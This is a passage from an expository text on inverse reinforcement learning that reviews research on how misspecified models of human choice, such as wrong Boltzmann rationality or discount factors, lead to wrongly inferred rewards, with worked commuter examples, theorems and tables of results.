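| Network, learns with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
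| Exact formula, assumes near-perfect planning | 71.9% | 98.1% | 96.1% | 96.7% |

The fifth row is what we would expect from Mindermann and Armstrong's proof. The network and the rewards together can match the person's actions, but the rewards are no better than random ones, which would earn about zero on average. Adding either assumption raises the score to well over 80%, and on average both learning methods beat a fixed assumption of perfect or Boltzmann planning.

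Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighs this benefit, because an exact planning formula earned 98.1% when the demonstrations came from a perfect planner. The formula also did better than the learning methods on noiseless hyperbolic discounters, even though it ignored their bias. But it averaged only 71.9% over all the simulated people, less than either learning method, so it must have done far worse on some of the others. The case against learning the planner is therefore weaker than their conclusion suggests.

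The scores may also overstate how well every method works. On these grids, a planner can earn most of the available reward by finding the best square and staying there, so a method can score well without inferring the other squares' rewards accurately. Each simulated person supplied 8,000 demonstrations with the same bias throughout, far more than anyone will collect from a real person. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different tasks, so a planner learned from someone's driving might not help to interpret their cooking.

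## What a wrong choice model does to the inferred reward

Every choice model an analyst fits to a real person will be at least slightly wrong. Even a small error can matter, because a model that predicts choices almost correctly can still lead to a reward that is far from correct.

### Good predictions and wrong rewards

In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behavior correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A helper that acted on the inferred reward would look for more boring tasks.

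A model that includes the goal could predict the person's choice correctly on all 100 days and still fit worse than a model with the wrong reward, because small errors in its probabilities can add up. Suppose the person does boring work on 99 of the days. The model with the wrong reward gives boring work a probability of 99% every day, while the model that includes the goal gives the person's actual choice a probability of 94% every day. Their log-likelihoods are −5.6 and −6.2, so the model with the wrong reward fits better.

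Steinhardt and Evans agree that a model with the right goal would also predict finer details, such as which parts of the task the person does first, but they warn against relying on this. For years, language models that predicted each word from the few words before it outperformed models built on grammatical structure, although linguists had good reasons to think the structure was real.

They also simulated procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper, a task with one point of tedium, and she leaves it until the last day. One observer assumes that she plans optimally apart from Boltzmann noise of unknown size. After six days of waiting, this observer is very confident that the paper is worth less to her than the tedium. When she finally writes it, the observer attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns to roughly the original estimate. A second observer, who allows for hyperbolic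 discounting, never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care about the paper.

### A tiny bias with a large effect

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether the error in the inferred reward must shrink as the choice model improves. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-likelihood per choice that an observer loses by using the model instead of the person's true choice rule.

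Their first theorem is discouraging. Take any task with a continuous range of actions, any assumed choice model and any set of demonstrations. There is then a person whose choice rule differs from the model by as small a divergence as we like, in every situation and under every reward, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The distance can be at least half the width of the whole range of candidate rewards. (The published bound is slightly larger, but it can't hold when the inferred reward is in the middle of the range.)

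In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter θ determines which end of the range the person prefers. θ is close to 0, but the person greatly overvalues a very narrow band of numbers around 1. When the person picks 1, the observer wrongly concludes that θ is close to 1. The band is so narrow that the person hardly ever picks a number inside it, so the observer's model is almost perfect on average.

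The theorem requires every observed action to be the person's most probable one. Such an action can still be atypical, because a tall, thin spike can be the highest point of a distribution and contain almost none of the probability. The bias also has to occur at exactly the actions that the observer recorded. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and think it is unlikely to occur in practice.

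### When the error stays bounded

Their second theorem gives conditions under which a better choice model does guarantee a better reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

Here θ̃ is the inferred reward parameter, θ* is the true one, and D is the KL divergence averaged over the situations the person encounters. The theorem assumes that an observer with the right choice rule would find exactly one best-fitting reward. It also assumes strong log-concavity, which means the log probability of each action, plotted against the reward parameter, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c.

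This condition roughly rules out actions that become less likely to be chosen as a reward rises and then more likely again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate has become even better. But the condition can fail in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move when a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

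They assume that both the person's choice rule and the observer's model are log-concave. With unlimited data, only the observer's model needs to be. The inferred reward can't fit the person's choices better than their true choice rule does, so its log-likelihood exceeds that of the true reward by at most D. Because the observer's model is log-concave, a small difference in log-likelihood implies a small distance between the rewards. The bound therefore also applies to people who follow the mixture model, whose probabilities are flat except for a sudden jump and so are not strongly log-concave.

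Suppose a commuter follows the mixture with ε = 0.4 and chooses only between routes A and B, where A is one point better. The commuter takes A 80% of the time. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 infers a gap of log 4, or 1.39 points, which is too large by 0.39. The divergence D is 0.013. If the observer considers only gaps between −2 and 2 points, c is 0.105 and the theorem limits the error to 0.5, which is close to the actual error. If the observer considers gaps between −10 and 10, c falls to 0.000045 and the limit is 24 points, which is more than the 20-point width of the range.

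The limit becomes useless because the Boltzmann curve flattens as the gap grows, so a tiny error in the predicted behaviour can correspond to a huge error in the value.

### Which departures are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suppose that the observer knows the person's policy exactly, as if from unlimited data, and finds a reward that explains it under the assumed choice model. They ask which departures from the model leave the inferred reward good enough by two standards. The weaker standard requires the true and inferred rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies, including bad ones, in the same order.

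| Observer assumes | Departures that preserve the optimal policies | Departures that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | None | None |
| Boltzmann, turn by turn | Any rule that gives every action some probability and makes the optimal actions the most probable | A different β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A different amount of noise only |

In the maximum causal entropy model, the person gets a bonus for randomness at every step, so situations with many good options become more valuable. When each action has only one possible result and there is no discounting, the model is the same as Boltzmann choice among whole trajectories.

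The middle row implies that an observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule when people follow a mixture will still infer a reward with the right optimal policies, provided that ε is strictly between 0 and 1. Under that condition, the mixture gives every action some probability and makes the best action the most probable. The result holds even if ε varies from place to place.

A Boltzmann observer can identify the best option and still get the rest of the ranking wrong. The commuter who takes A 73.1% of the time and B and C 13.4% each leads the observer to infer rewards of about (1.7, 0, 0), when the true ones are (10, 9, 0). The observer correctly ranks A first but rates B and C as equally good. If A closed, a navigation app using these inferred rewards would send the commuter down C half the time, and each of those drives would take nine minutes longer than B.

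The weaker guarantee covers only people whose most probable action would be optimal if they chose perfectly later. It doesn't cover the earlier commuter who foresaw their own trembles, because that commuter usually took an 8-point route when a 9-point one was available.

It also fails if the observer models choices among whole routes. Suppose a left turn leads to one route worth 9 and a right turn leads to twenty routes worth 10 each. A mixture commuter with ε = 0.4 at each junction turns right 80% of the time and takes each of the twenty routes equally often. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice among all 21 routes at β = 1 would expect a right turn about 95% of the time if the routes were equally good. Because the commuter turns right less often than that, the observer infers that the left route is 1.6 points better than each of the others, when it is actually one point worse.

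The theorem covers people who make careless mistakes, but not people who err consistently. The commuter who imagines roadworks and the walker who gives in at the doughnut shop usually take the wrong action, so no guarantee applies to either of them.

### Models that are almost right

A guarantee of exactly the same ranking is a strict requirement, and an observer might accept a nearly correct one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in the opposite order, and about 0.5 if the rewards are unrelated. A small distance also limits how much a helper can lose by pursuing the inferred reward.

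They prove that under any choice rule whose probabilities change smoothly with the rewards, including the Boltzmann rule, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can completely reverse the inferred ranking. For example, suppose routes A, B and C are worth (100.01, 100, 100) to one commuter and (99.99, 100, 100) to another. At β = 1 the first takes route A 33.6% of the time and the second 33.1%, although A is the first commuter's best route and the second's worst. An observer who gets the choice rule slightly wrong, or who has only a limited number of recorded drives, could confuse the two.

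This result is less serious than it sounds, because these commuters hardly care which route they take. Mistaking one for the other would add almost no time to either one's trip. The distance treats the mistake as a total failure because it compares only rankings, not how strongly each commuter prefers one route to another. An observer could exclude such pairs by assuming that the person prefers some options to others by more than a minimum amount.

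The results about discounting are harder to dismiss. Skalse and Abate proved that in any environment where actions affect what happens next, however small the error in the discount factor, there are rewards for which the inferred reward is at least 0.5 away from the true one, about as far as an unrelated reward. They had presumed in the earlier 2022 paper that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to a nearly correct ranking.

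To see why, suppose one of the commuter's routes goes through a tunnel. Take any reward, add 990 points for entering the tunnel, and subtract 1,000 points one step later for leaving it. A commuter with a discount factor of 0.99 values the later loss at 990 points on entry, so the changes cancel and behaviour stays the same. With a discount factor of 0.98, the loss counts as only 980 points, so the tunnel gets a bonus of 10. Scaling up both amounts makes this bonus as large as we like, and reversing their signs turns it into a penalty. If the commuter uses 0.99 and the observer assumes 0.98, the commuter drives identically under two rewards that differ only by such a change, so the observer infers the same reward in both cases. But under the observer's discount factor, the two rewards can rank policies in opposite orders, so no inferred reward can be close to both.

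Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even an observer with the correct choice model can't guarantee that the inferred reward will be useful in a new environment where actions have different effects. Suppose a walker on ice who aims right lands directly to the right, to the upper right or to the lower right, with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each of these moves averages 1. So does a reward of −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal. The walker behaves the same under both rewards on ice, but on dry ground, where aiming right always leads directly to the right, the move earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

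These examples depend on strange rewards, with huge values that almost cancel or bonuses for slipping. Real people are unlikely to have such rewards, and an observer who considers only simple ones, such as a penalty per minute of travel, would never infer them. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate rewards could help, but point out that the true reward must still be among them.

Hong and colleagues can prove that the reward error shrinks as the error in the discount factor shrinks because they assume that only one candidate reward fits best, which rules out pairs like the two tunnel rewards. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real problems. They also object to measuring error by the distance between reward parameters, since doubling every reward changes the parameters a lot without changing the ranking.

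### Tests with simulated and human players

The theorems give reasons for both optimism and pessimism, so Hong and colleagues tested the effect of ordinary biases. They first simulated people crossing three small grids with lava in them. Each person could head for a distant goal worth 3 points or a nearer square worth 1. The observer assumed noisy but unbiased planning and inferred the value of the distant goal. Some of the simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, and others gave too little weight to later rewards. As these biases grew, so did the KL divergence and the error in the inferred value, but small divergences always came with small errors.

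The results were similar in a version of the game Lunar Lander in which the observer had to infer the landing pad's position. Some simulated players misjudged the power of their thrusters, and others had stopped training too early.

In a test with human data, the researchers recorded ten people playing the game and trained a network to imitate them. The people tended to misjudge gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the observer a series of choice models that blended this network with a near-optimal player. The observer inferred the position of the pad more accurately as the network's share increased, and small errors in the model never led to large errors in the inferred reward.

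This is encouraging, but the test was easy in two ways. The observer had only one number to infer, so there were few ways to explain the behaviour with a wrong reward. Each improvement to the choice model also mixed in more of the correct answer, whereas a researcher who adds hyperbolic discounting to a model of a real person can't be sure that the change makes the model more accurate.

### Why a low β is safer

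The strongest practical argument for the Boltzmann rule is that the observer can lower β and draw weaker conclusions when someone's choices are a poor guide to what they want, whatever the reason. Ghosal and colleagues found that setting β too high does much more harm than setting it too low.

The commuter who takes A on four evenings and B on the fifth illustrates the asymmetry. The table shows the probability that observers who assume different values of β assign to each of the three original candidate rewards.

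| Assumed β | Saves time (10, 9, 0) | Slightly prefers B (9, 10, 0) | Does not care (0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.6% | 36.7% | 13.7% |
| 1 | 90.6% | 4.5% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 61.3% | 0% | 38.7% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 0% | 98.9% |

The observer with β = 0.1 is unsure but favors the true reward. After 25 evenings with the same proportions, it would be 82% confident in that reward. The observer with β = 10 is confident in the wrong reward, and more evenings would make it more confident. Chan and colleagues also used β = 10 for the Boltzmann observer that did so badly with biased people.

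Skalse and Abate's theorem that a wrong β is harmless assumes an observer who can compensate by rescaling the reward. The table doesn't contradict it, because the observer there has only three candidates and can't rescale them. Most real methods limit the size of rewards in some way, so β matters for them.

Ghosal and colleagues support their finding with a proof that if a person chooses perfectly, the true reward fits best at every β. The proof overlooks the denominator of the Boltzmann rule, and the claim isn't true in general. At β = 1, five evenings on A are 4.8 times as likely under (10, 0, 0) as under (10, 9, 0), even if (10, 9, 0) is the true reward. A weaker claim does hold: if someone picks the best of n options, the true reward gives that choice a probability of at least 1/n at any β. If they pick a worse option, this probability approaches zero as β rises. A low β therefore slows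 learning, but it never makes the person's choices nearly impossible under the true reward.

In the simulations, people gave five responses for each of four known rewards, and the observer used these to estimate β. The observer then saw five responses for an unknown reward and compared 1,000 candidate rewards. When people followed the Boltzmann rule, the observer inferred the reward almost as well with the fitted β as with the true one, and much better than with β = 1 if the people were very noisy.

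Fitting β led to better inferred rewards than setting it to 1 for short-sighted people and for people who attend mainly to the peak of an experience, but it made no difference for people with an optimism bias. An observer who knew the bias often did much better still. With extremely short-sighted people, the Boltzmann rule could match the behaviour closely, but it did so equally well with almost every candidate reward, so good predictions were again no evidence that the inferred reward was good.

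Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who moved around a grid with slippery controls and compared pairs of recorded paths. Fitting β to each person's responses on four rewards improved inference of a fifth reward from demonstrations. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the program could choose which type of feedback to request, since it could avoid asking for demonstrations from people who were bad at giving them. The sample was small, but the mistakes came from people instead of a simulation.

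Lowering β can mute misleading evidence but can't correct it. Recall the naive walker, who values the café at 10 points and doughnuts at 6 but enters the doughnut shop 93.5% of the times they reach it. An observer who knew these values and fitted β to choices at the shop door would get β = 0, the lowest value allowed, and would then learn nothing from such choices. That is still much better than concluding that the walker prefers doughnuts. (A negative β would fit even better, but the observer would then misread every sensible choice the walker made elsewhere.)

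### A separate β for each judgement

A single β mutes good and bad evidence alike. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead give each comparison of chatbot responses its own β:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-k\,(t-D_i)\big)}$$

D_i is a language model judge's estimate of the probability that a cognitive bias led the annotator to choice i. The threshold t sets where β starts to fall, and k sets how sharply it falls. β is near 1 for choices that look unbiased and near 0 for those that look biased.

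The biases they study include the conjunction fallacy. When psychologists describe Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who joined anti-nuclear demonstrations, most people judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. They simulated annotators who often preferred the biased answer, then trained a chatbot on these preferences with RLHF. The table shows how often the chatbot gave the correct answer on questions held back from training. Before training, it was right 42.4% of the time.

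| Biased choices for each correct one | Fixed β = 1 | Separate β for each choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β did no better than 1, as expected. If annotators prefer the biased answer three times out of four, the Boltzmann rule scores it higher by (log 3)/β, so changing β changes the size of the gap but not its direction. With a separate β for each choice, the correct answer scores higher if the annotators who chose it have a β more than three times that of the others. If biased choices outnumber correct ones five to one, the ratio of the two β values must exceed five.

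This is no longer really a model of how people choose, because β depends on which answer the annotator picked. Suppose the correct answer is two points better, and β is 1 for people who choose it and 0.1 for people who don't. The formula then gives the two choices probabilities of 88% and 45%, which add up to more than 100%. The method is better understood as a way to weight evidence by how much the judge trusts it.

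Much of the improvement therefore depends on the judge. For the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the method raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four on which it was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge was consistently wrong, and reversed its verdicts there. They compared their method only with fixed and random values of β, so the results can't show how much the annotators' choices added to the judge's verdicts.

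Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting a language model decide which preferences to discount. They defend the method by limiting it to biases that psychologists have studied for decades. That defense works for the Linda problem, because one answer violates the laws of probability. The right judgment is less clear for the people who accepted a slightly lower average score to build the stable tower of cups. If the judge classified their caution as a bias, the reward model would give little weight to a preference they may have had.
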